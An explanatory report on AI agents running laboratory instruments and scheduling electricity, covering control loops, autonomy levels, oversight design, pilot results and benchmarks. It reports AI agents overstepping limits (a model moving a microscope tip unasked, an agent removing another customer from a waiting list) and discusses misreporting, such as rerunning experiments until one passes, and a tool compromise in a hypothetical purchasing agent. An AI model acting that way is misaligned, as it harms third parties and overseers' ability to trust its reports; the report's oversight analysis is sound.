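# AI agents in laboratories, power systems and supply chains: oversight, failures and assurance

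## What does it mean for an AI agent to run an operation?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses its own next actions and carries them out through software or equipment. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, does the planning. A developer adds instructions, a memory and tools that turn the model's text into actions, such as starting a pump, querying a stock database or placing an order. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies, also counts controls on the agent and logs of its actions as components.

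Laboratories, power systems and supply chains automated much of their work long before language models existed, using thermostats, relays and reordering rules that act without a person. Comparing agents with this older automation helps show what they add.

### The control loop

Suppose a chemical reaction in a heated, stirred reactor has to stay at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the target value, called the setpoint, and calculates how much heat to supply. An actuator, here the heater, supplies that heat, and the sensor measures again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, describes industrial control in terms of these same parts. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and motors.

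The simplest useful controller makes heater power proportional to the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. Suppose it supplies 10% of full power for each degree of error. At 76 °C it supplies 40%, at 79 °C it supplies 10%, and at 80 °C nothing. But a hot vessel loses heat all the time. If holding it near 80 °C takes 20% power, the temperature settles at about 78 °C, where the error is just large enough to produce that 20%. Engineers usually correct this with two more terms:

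*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the heater power and the three *K*s are constants that an engineer tunes. The middle term grows as long as any error persists, which removes the two-degree shortfall. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. Overshoot happens because heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a controller that applies too much power is still heating after the vessel has reached the target temperature.

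Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint for an inner one. An agent usually works in the outer loop. It reads the temperature and perhaps a purity measurement, decides that 82 °C would be better, writes the new setpoint, and checks again later, while the fast inner loop controls the heating. In the sense used here, an agent runs an operation when it closes an outer loop of this kind, so that its own reading of the results determines what it does next. Delay is a problem for this loop too. If the vessel needs twenty minutes to respond and the agent checks after one, a correct change looks like a failed one, and the agent may move the setpoint further.

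### The layers of an industrial system

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which stacks its equipment and software in levels. The table applies it to the reactor.

| Level | What sits there | In the reactor's plant | Where an agent could attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometer, heater, valves | Only as a source of data |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small industrial computer holding 80 °C | Poor fit: timing is strict |
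| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's screen, with alarms and setpoints | Reading values, proposing or writing setpoints |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Batch schedule, database of past measurements | Planning batches and maintenance |
| 4–5 | Business systems | Orders, stock, finance | Buying materials, changing the production plan |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, uses the same model. It places predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. This is partly a matter of speed. NIST gives control loop cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes, and a language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow for the faster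 loops. Reliability is another reason, as the two agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

An agent kept at the business level can still affect the equipment without connecting to the plant network. If it raises next week's production target, the scheduling software adds batches, the supervisory software loads their setpoints, and the heater switches on.

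Protection against dangerous commands therefore has to work regardless of where they came from. An interlock is a device or rule that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds, whatever command the controlling software sends. In the reactor, an interlock might keep the heater off whenever the stirrer has stopped. Plants with serious hazards add safety systems, often independent of the ordinary controls, that bring the equipment to a safe state, which is a condition it can reach and stay in without causing harm. For the reactor, that might mean heater off and cooling on. Some operations have no convenient safe state. For example, disconnecting a generator protects it but removes power that others on the grid still need.

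### Script, optimiser and agent

All three of these can change the reactor's temperature without a person at the keyboard. They differ in who chooses the action, and when.

With a fixed script, the programmer chooses every step in advance, such as heating to 80 °C, holding for two hours and then cooling. The script may contain branches, but the programmer writes those in advance too, and an engineer can in principle test them all.

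An engineer using a numerical optimiser chooses beforehand what may vary, what counts as good and which limits apply. An algorithm then picks the values during the run. For example, it might search for the temperature *T* that minimises cost *C*(*T*) subject to 75 ≤ *T* ≤ 85. The answer may surprise the engineer, but it will be within that range. If the cost function leaves out something important, such as wear on the vessel, the result won't account for it.

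An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, such as "finish this batch by Friday with under 2% impurity", and decides during the run what kinds of action to take. It might change the temperature, order a purer reagent, move another batch, or email a technician. Its tools and permissions limit what it can do, but nobody has listed the sequences in which it might use them. The same inputs can also lead to different actions, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. Testers therefore can't check every path the agent might take, although they could for the script.

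Real systems mix the three. An agent may call an optimiser to choose a temperature and a script to carry out the heating. Some autonomous systems contain no language model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the term self-driving laboratory for one in which the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop. A robot that runs a fixed list of experiments does not qualify, even if it needs very little help. King traces the design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery described in 2015, which used machine learning to pick its next experiments well before today's agents.

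### Four degrees of autonomy

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces attempts to grade automation from the ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. Four degrees of automation are enough to classify agents in operations.

At the lowest level, advice, the agent recommends a setpoint, such as 82 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter it. With action after approval, the agent prepares the change and the software holds it until a person consents. With bounded delegation, a person approves limits in advance and the agent acts alone within them. For example, it may choose any setpoint from 78 to 84 °C, with at most one change every half hour, until the batch ends. With unrestricted action, the agent may do whatever its tools and credentials permit,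 and people learn of it afterwards.

These degrees combine an agent's autonomy with the range of actions it can take, which are worth separating. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer) and treat it as separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do very little, while an agent with a dozen powerful tools has low autonomy if it must ask before using any of them. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The dangerous combination is a wide range of actions and no requirement to consult anyone. Staffing is a separate matter, since bounded delegation can run with an operator watching the screen or overnight in an empty building.

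Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can keep it low however capable the model becomes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, goes further and argues that the degree of autonomy should rise and fall during operation. Shajari's example is a trading agent approved to act alone under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent must work within smaller limits, get approval before acting or only give advice, even though the agent itself has not changed. The evidence so far comes from scripted tests against a simulated broker, which show that such a mechanism can be built but not that it restricts the agent at the right time.

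### Why operations differ from office work

Operations usually lack the easily reversed actions that make light oversight sufficient in an office example from IMDA's framework. Dayos, a Singapore software company, gave an agent its internal IT requests after scoring each type by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review would be. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the first group every two weeks, which is enough because every action in that group can be undone.

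A fortnightly audit of a reactor would find batches only after they had spoiled, and nobody can reverse heat damage to a product or recover a consumed sample. Commercial actions can be just as irreversible once they create obligations to someone else, as signing a contract does. Even a small commercial action can harm a third party. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task and then could not reverse the removal.

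Effects also take time to appear. A contaminated cell culture may look healthy for days, and an excessive order becomes excess stock only when the lorries arrive. Until then, the agent keeps acting on wrong information. Approvals can also become outdated. In another of Shajari's examples, an order is approved and waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit shrinks. Unless the system checks the limit again at submission, the order still goes through on the old approval.

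A purchasing agent also has to deal with other parties, such as suppliers who adjust their prices and rivals who respond to shortages. King observes that nature does not try to deceive an experimenter, and to that extent a laboratory agent has an easier job. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that sets off a series of wrong reorders, and suppliers may react to each of those orders.

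The remaining difference is time. A person can prevent harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

and the right-hand side varies enormously between settings.

Grid protection is at one extreme. When a protective relay detects a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the affected equipment, as NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) explains. Relays do this without human involvement, and the fastest operate in a few milliseconds, which is too quick for a language model to make the decision.

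Grid dispatch, which tells generators how much to produce, is slower. Many markets recalculate it every five minutes, which gives an operator time to query one odd instruction but not to rework them all. Its consequences, however, can unfold much faster than that. According to figures that EPRI (2025), an American power research institute, took from European grid operators, generators totalling 2.2 GW tripped in southern Spain within 20 seconds on 28 April 2025. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The expert panel's report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of those operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnections themselves. AI agents were not among them, but operators would have just as little time to respond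 if an agent's mistake caused such a failure. A control centre that polled its equipment once a minute, an example interval from NIST, could have missed the whole 20 seconds.

A laboratory run lasts hours or days, but an irreversible step within it, such as a robot dispensing the wrong liquid, may take only two seconds. Supervisors need to know when those steps occur, which they cannot work out from the length of the run.

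The limit on withdrawing a purchase order is commercial. The buyer can often withdraw it until the supplier accepts, and sometimes until the goods ship, depending on the contract. A supplier with an automated ordering system may accept at once.

### Safety, security, reliability and assurance

People use the words "safety", "security" and "reliability" loosely, but they mean different things, and an agent can satisfy one while failing another. Safety means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Security means protecting systems and information from unauthorised access, use, disruption or change. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions.

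A controller that steadily holds a dangerously wrong setpoint for a month is reliable but unsafe. One that shuts the reactor down at every stray reading may be safe, but it makes the plant impossible to run. If an intruder changes the setpoint, that is a security failure, which may then lead to a safety failure.

Reliability needs particular care with agents because they take many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task finishes without error about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. This is a rough guide, since real errors are not independent and agents catch some of their own, but it shows why an agent can score well on single actions and still be unreliable over a long run.

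Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the work of producing them. Whether the evidence is sufficient depends largely on that use. Shajari distinguishes between valid evidence and applicable evidence. If an agent is carefully tested on one reaction and the plant then switches to another, the test is still valid, but it no longer supports letting the agent run the reactor.

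### What any oversight arrangement must settle

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for purchasing. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

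The company had not properly settled what the agent may do. These permissions cover which tools it can use, the limits on each, and when those limits change. A purchasing agent that needs to read contracts does not necessarily need to edit them.

What the agent can observe also matters. A message that a command succeeded usually means that some software accepted it, which is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that the valve opened. The gap between reported and actual success is wide in biology. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the things that can ruin a sound experimental plan, and proposes that instruments report evidence that software can check.

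Someone must be able to stop the agent, and the stop must either bring the equipment to a safe state or hand it to a person who can do so in the time available. Closing the program is not enough, because if the agent has set a reactor to 95 °C, the lower-level controller will keep holding it there. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

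The records have to let an investigator reconstruct what the agent read, which tools it called, what it changed and who approved the changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC want the logs to identify the agent separately from any ordinary user or machine. The 2026 guidance also recommends denying the agent write access to its own logs, because an investigator can't rely on logs that the agent can edit.

The last question is who is responsible for the result. The company that supplied the model, the integrator who connected it to the equipment and the operator who set its limits may each have contributed to a failure, and the cause is harder to trace when agents pass work to one another. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that humans remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The organisation should specify which humans before the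 agent starts work, both in its contracts with suppliers and in its own assignment of duties.

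## What happens when an agent controls laboratory instruments?

Laboratory instruments usually come with their own control programs, and programs from different manufacturers rarely exchange data. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the Italian software company noze, reports that the neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten had to launch seven programs in a fixed order to run one microscope at the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. An agent can't run an experiment on such equipment until someone gives it a common way to send commands to every device and read the results.

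### How an agent reaches an instrument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of one such interface on 27 August 2026. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it began developing with Janelia, gives each device a driver, a program that translates between the device and a computer. Every driver accepts the same basic commands. "Read" returns a value, such as a temperature, and "write" changes one.

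The driver also stores facts that an agent could not work out from code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The user enters these as tags in plain language, or answers an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

Suppose a user limits a microscope's laser to 30 milliwatts. The agent finds the device on the network, opens the reference file, reads the current power and writes a new value of 20, which the driver passes to the laser. If the agent writes 50 instead, the driver should reject the value, even if the agent ignored the reference file. Ruetten values the limits because too much laser power would bleach her samples.

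Agents can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting AI models to software), through a command line or in code files. When a language model would be too slow, the agent can write a program that issues the commands, start it, and read the results afterwards.

A driver can enforce only the limits someone has entered. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. If the user types 300 milliwatts instead of 30, the driver will enforce 300. Its limits also can't stop commands sent through the manufacturer's own program. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the enforcement works, because Anthropic had published no specification, conformance tests or written security model when noze checked on 29 August.

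Laboratories already had common interfaces. SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018, gives software a machine-readable description of each instrument's commands and lets it find instruments on a network. OPC UA LADS, released in January 2024, provides a shared model of laboratory devices, including details such as calibration status. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, argues that such standards suit a scheduling program, which may use a measurement to choose its next step but has a fixed set of actions. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol for agents, criticises SiLA 2 for having no way to state physical safety limits or reserve an instrument for one user. A competitor has an interest in finding gaps, but without reservations, two agents sharing a plate reader could each send it a plate. MHS differs mainly in that its device descriptions are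 meant for a language model to read. None of the pilots compared it with the older standards, so they can't show that it is safer.

In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), the agent built for a laboratory control system called EOS performs read-only operations automatically and needs the user's consent for anything that changes the laboratory's state. But a command labelled "read" can have physical effects. Checking a temperature that a sensor already records is harmless, but starting a new measurement may use up material or expose a specimen to light. It would be safer to classify commands for approval by what they do to the sample.

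### A controller that an agent wrote

QuEra builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, which it controls with lasers that must hold their frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Vibration or a change in temperature can break this "lock" and stop the machine. The laser may also settle at a wrong frequency and still appear locked. Recovery therefore requires pushing the laser out of the wrong state, locking it at the right frequency and checking the wavelength against an absolute reference. This takes an expert five to ten minutes. A script that QuEra's engineers had written by hand took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time.

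QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company used Claude to improve a laser control script on a test rig with about $0.7 million of hardware. Four instances of the model worked in a cycle, which they repeated hundreds of times overnight. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the live laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. Engineers set the scope, reviewed the work and decided what would count as proof. The finished script reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and adjusts only the controls that need it.

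QuEra then tested the script without the agent, running 100 trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. The laser returned to the right frequency in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier disturbances and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. In the other five trials, the script correctly reported failure.

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have shifted that rate. The textbook formula works badly close to 100%, so it is better to use Wilson's:

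(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 695/700, *n* = 700 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 99.3% ± 0.6 points, or about 98.7% to 99.9%. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and these probably were not. QuEra traced all five misses to one condition of the rig, so they are closer to a single event than to five. If that condition is more common in another building, the success rate there could fall outside the interval.

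The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, in a working laboratory with people walking past, and recovered every time. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 7% for 43 trials. These natural faults therefore support the 99.3% figure, but there are too few to confirm it.

The controller is a fixed script under the definitions in the previous section. QuEra (2026) calls it a conventional, fully inspectable program, and it runs without a language model. The 99.3% is therefore the reliability of a program that an agent wrote. The test did not measure how reliable an agent would be if it made each recovery decision itself.

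The agent still takes part in a second task, tuning the lock to reduce noise. It adjusted twelve interacting settings and evaluated about 12,500 candidates, and any candidate that broke the lock was reversed at once. Before tuning, the unattended laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it ran for about 19 hours without losing it. By the same rule of thumb, a rate of one loss every six hours is still plausible, and would be a tenfold improvement.

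QuEra then compared the result with a specialist's manual tune, using an instrument the agent could not influence. The two tunes were indistinguishable across most of the measured band, but the specialist's tune left a resonance near 220 kHz that the agent's settings suppressed about a thousandfold.

Laser locking is unusually well suited to control by an agent. A failed attempt wastes a few seconds, the laser can be returned to its earlier state, and an absolute reference shows whether the recovery worked. Experiments on biological samples often have none of these advantages.

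### When the fault is physical

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a routine measurement of protein concentration, which requires a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work in sequence. Claude had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of the protein albumin. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. It also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

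Foam was harder to deal with. Bubbles in a viscous solution change the volume that the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distort the final optical reading. When Claude received an error caused by bubbles, it retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred the liquid and produced more foam. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did this for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to reusable instructions for later runs.

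Retrying is sensible for many software faults because a failed attempt leaves the situation unchanged. If each network request has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail only 0.8% of the time. In the foaming well, each attempt made the next more likely to fail and used up more of the sample. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice after a failure as whether to retry, adjust the protocol or avoid the conditions that caused it. To choose well, an agent needs to know what the failed attempt did to the material, and an error code may not include that.

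Anthropic attributes the problem to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images. The agent at QuEra had a similar weakness and could not diagnose hardware faults. Better sensors and more detailed instructions can help with known faults. Mint's *Anthropic's new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* relays examples of the detail required, which Cristian Ponce, chief executive of the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, gave to *Nature*: the liquid's viscosity, the speed at which the robot draws it up and the pipette's exact position. Much of this is knowledge that technicians have never written down.

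### When the agent changes the experiment

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The plate reader had no programming interface, so their driver operated it through its on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, whereas a supplier's integration usually takes weeks.

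Before the experiment, the researchers created six faults to test the system: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the right kind of test because it checks whether the equipment refuses to act when it should, but six faults is a small sample. A system that missed 39% of faults would still block all six about one time in twenty. The researchers also chose the faults, so the result can't be extended to faults they didn't think of.

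The agent, which Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies as Claude Opus 4.8, then ran a dose-response experiment without human involvement. In these experiments, a robot dilutes a substance in steps, an instrument measures the response at each concentration, and software fits a curve to the results. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug. On the first run, the highest concentrations saturated the measurement, and *R*², the share of the variation that the curve explains, fell below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a new one. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it.

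The team had designed the workflow to allow the change, and an expert would probably have made it too. Even so, the agent used three different powers: it judged a result inadequate, consumed more material and altered the experiment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that a laboratory should grant these powers separately. A spare plate of dye costs little, but with a patient's only tissue sample, a laboratory might let the agent judge the result and require a person to decide what happens next. At the University of Washington, for instance, an agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and leaves the decision to stop it to a researcher.

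Repeating an experiment until it looks right also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a worthless result has a 10% chance of passing the quality check. An agent allowed five tries then has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one pass. If it reports only the run that passed, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Carnegie Mellon's case was milder because it involved only one repeat, which had a clear physical reason. The general remedy is to set the rules for repeats before the run and keep a record of every plate, including discarded ones.

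### Where the published figures differ

Anthropic published its own versions of the pilots, and some of them don't match what the partners reported.

| Subject | Anthropic's version | Partner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Time four QuEra specialists spent on the old script | Several months | Two to three weeks |
| Effect of tuning QuEra's laser | Residual error cut about tenfold, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts | Residual frequency noise cut fivefold |
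| Tetsuwan's model of pipetting precision against the manufacturer's datasheet | Better in 31 of 45 sessions, *p* ≈ 0.001 | Better in 33 of 45 sessions, *p* ≈ 0.003 |
| Tetsuwan's removal of bubbles from a reagent | The agent finds a centrifuge on the network and sends it commands | A person carries the sample to a centrifuge and back |

The two noise figures may both be right, because they could describe different quantities. The figures for Tetsuwan's model can't be reconciled that way. If the model and the datasheet were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 31 wins in 45 sessions would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, not 0.1%. The two numbers Tetsuwan itself reports are consistent with each other. The discrepancy about the centrifuge matters most for judging autonomy, because Anthropic's version leaves out a person the recovery depended on.

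Partners in a product launch also have reason to choose tasks that went well. Tests that set the tasks in advance and count every failure give a better estimate of how often agents fail.

### What benchmarks show about error rates

An atomic force microscope maps the height of a surface by moving a fine tip across it on a flexible arm called a cantilever. Operating one takes skill, and a careless movement can damage the tip or the sample. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of a real microscope. In their system, a planner passes work to one agent for the microscope and another for the data. They tested it with four models on 100 tasks, running each task three times.

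GPT-4o did best, completing 65% of tasks. It completed 88% of the tasks that involved only looking up a procedure, but 23% of those that also involved analysing an image. The table shows the share of all 300 trials that ended in each type of failure, for the best model and the worst.

| Type of error | What went wrong | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The agent's program did not work, even after repeated corrections | 21.7% | 32.0% |
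| Agent selection | The planner gave the task to the wrong specialised agent | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| Tool selection | The agent chose the wrong tool | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Instruction adherence | The agent did something other than what the user asked | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Total | | 29.0% | 66.6% |

Llama 3.3 failed in 60.6% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 51.6%. Claude's result surprised the researchers because Claude had led earlier written tests on materials science, but knowing the subject evidently did not make a model good at running the instrument.

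Code errors were the most common failure, but a program that doesn't run will often leave the microscope untouched. Failures to follow instructions were rarer and potentially worse. In one case, GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. Mandal and colleagues call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking". Some of these trials produced the correct final result, so a test that checked only the result would have missed the problem.

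As a safeguard, the researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment and factory calibration, and left these to trained people. This makes a dangerous command less likely but not impossible, because a model could remember the command from its training. The researchers themselves suggest that sleepwalking may happen because models act from memory. Blocking the command in the driver would be a stronger safeguard than withholding the documentation.

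All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current agents, though the kinds of error are more likely to have lasted. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a newer test from a company that sells laboratory software, measures whether models can find the changes that scientists made to get real protocols to work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and GPT-5.6 47.1%. The models tended to give answers that looked sensible on paper but ignored calibration, treated an impure sample as pure or overlooked details of physical technique, which is the same kind of problem as Genentech's foam.

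Benchling's models proposed changes without operating equipment. The test of AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot, was closer to real operation. Its developers tried 20 designs of the agent, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The final version loaded valid instructions for the first four experiments every time, but the physical robot could fully execute only two of the five. The success rate for writing instructions can therefore be much higher than the rate for finishing experiments. Neither test measured how often a current agent takes actions that nobody asked for, which a laboratory would want to know before leaving one unattended overnight.

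### Three kinds of laboratory harm

An agent in a laboratory can injure someone or damage equipment, destroy samples, and produce false results. The protections against each are different, and a laboratory that has one may lack the others.

Injury and equipment damage are the best understood risks. A robotic arm can strike a person or an instrument, and a wrong calibration can ruin a microscope. Interlocks, emergency stops and limits in the driver software address these risks directly because engineers can define safe operation as rules for the machine, such as a maximum speed or a region the arm may not enter.

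A laboratory can lose samples even when every machine stays within its limits. Genentech's pipette did nothing mechanically dangerous when it filled the well with foam. A laser power that is safe for the microscope may bleach a specimen, so a limit protects the specimen only if someone has set it for that specimen, and the right value changes between experiments. Limits on quantity also help. A rule that the agent may use two spare plates but never the last portion of a sample caps the loss from any mistake, including one that nobody foresaw.

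Invalid science is the hardest to notice, because it may trigger no alarm and cause no visible damage. Tetsuwan measured 9,143 liquid dispenses to improve its model of pipetting precision. Its researchers found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, although the pipettes and the reader had worked properly. If the agent had always tested one setting at the edge and another in the middle, it could have mistaken evaporation for a difference between the settings. Tetsuwan's corrections included randomising the order of dispensing, which stops this kind of effect from consistently favouring one setting.

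Other causes build up slowly. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift and reagents age, so the same recipe can give different results a month apart. An agent that keeps adjusting the recipe in response may be compensating for a change in the reagent. Running a reference sample at intervals would reveal this, and a record of calibration status, which OPC UA LADS supports, would help an investigator find the cause.

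Errors can also occur when software interprets the measurements. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none was new, and *Nature* later published a correction. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) use the episode to argue that people must stay involved in interpreting results as well as in running the equipment. Speed makes such errors worse, since an automated laboratory can apply the same faulty analysis to dozens of samples before anyone examines the first.

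QuEra's comparison on a separate instrument is a good model for preventing this. The people who check a result should use a measurement that the agent did not optimise and could not alter. Where no such instrument exists, a second laboratory can repeat the most important results by hand.

### Who reviews hazards before a run

Device limits offer little protection against deliberate misuse, because a harmful experiment can consist entirely of permitted steps. Someone has to review the purpose, materials and expected product together before the machines start. In an ordinary laboratory, the lead scientist and the institution's safety staff can share this work. In a remote laboratory, it is less obvious who should do it. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that Ginkgo Bioworks lets researchers anywhere submit experiments to its automated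 systems from $39 a run. The customer knows the purpose, but the facility controls the equipment and is the last party able to refuse, so it needs its own qualified reviewer who does not answer to the customer. Approval should cover a specific protocol and specific materials, and the agent should have to stop and request a new review before going beyond them. Software can help by flagging requests, but a named person should make the decision and have the authority to reject the run. Anthropic is still developing its safeguards against misuse of MHS, so a laboratory that joins the preview cannot rely on the standard for this review.

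## What can go wrong when agents schedule electricity?

Unlike most laboratory experiments, a power grid can't be paused while someone investigates a problem, because its lines store almost no energy and generation has to match consumption at every moment. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If the frequency moves too far, automatic equipment starts to disconnect generators or customers.

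### How operators schedule a grid

Scheduling starts with a forecast. On the day before, operators decide which power stations will run in each hour, a step called unit commitment. They can't leave it until later because a large steam plant may need many hours to start. Software searches for the cheapest plan:

minimise Σₜ Σᵢ [*c*ᵢ(*p*ᵢₜ) + start-up costs], subject to Σᵢ *p*ᵢₜ = *d*ₜ in every hour *t*

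Here *p*ᵢₜ is the output of station *i* in hour *t*, *c*ᵢ is the cost of that output, and *d*ₜ is the forecast demand. Other constraints keep each station within its limits, hold some capacity in reserve and prevent lines from overloading.

The forecast is always somewhat wrong, so dispatch software recalculates how much each running station should produce, often every five minutes. Frequency control corrects the remaining mismatches between supply and demand. When the frequency falls, governors on the turbines admit more steam or water within seconds. A central program, automatic generation control, then sends corrections to selected generators every few seconds until the frequency is back to normal. Protective relays act faster still, using their own measurements and operating independently of the schedule and any software agent.

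The schedule also has to leave room for failures. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working if any one component fails. Suppose two lines supply a city and each can carry 600 MW. Together they could deliver 1,200 MW, but the operator schedules no more than 600 so that either line could carry everything if the other failed. Engineers check this by simulating each possible failure in turn, a process called contingency analysis.

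### What AI does in late 2026

Machine learning can forecast demand, sunshine and wind for scheduling electricity, but most grid operators don't yet use it that way. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI for managing equipment and planning, and 23% used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions and preferred to use it only for advice.

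Agents built on language models have a narrower role. The clearest case in production is at CAISO, California's grid operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day, power companies send it more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that agents now analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. They check how the grid model represents each outage, estimate its effect on the market and compare it with past outages. Another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions.

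Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the agents with CAISO, and gives figures for their speed but none for their errors. The errors that matter most are problems the agents fail to flag. If 2% of each night's 500 requests contained a serious problem and the agents missed one in ten of those, they would miss one every night. Reviewers would then have to find it in a request the agents had marked as normal.

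Most other agents are in pilots or research. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has built an agent for control rooms, and Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* reports that it had read-only access to data in its pilots. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado are developing eGridGPT, which gives operators recommendations based on simulations. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* also describes the laboratory's separate alarm tool, which proposes actions, such as a new dispatch, for the operator to accept or reject.

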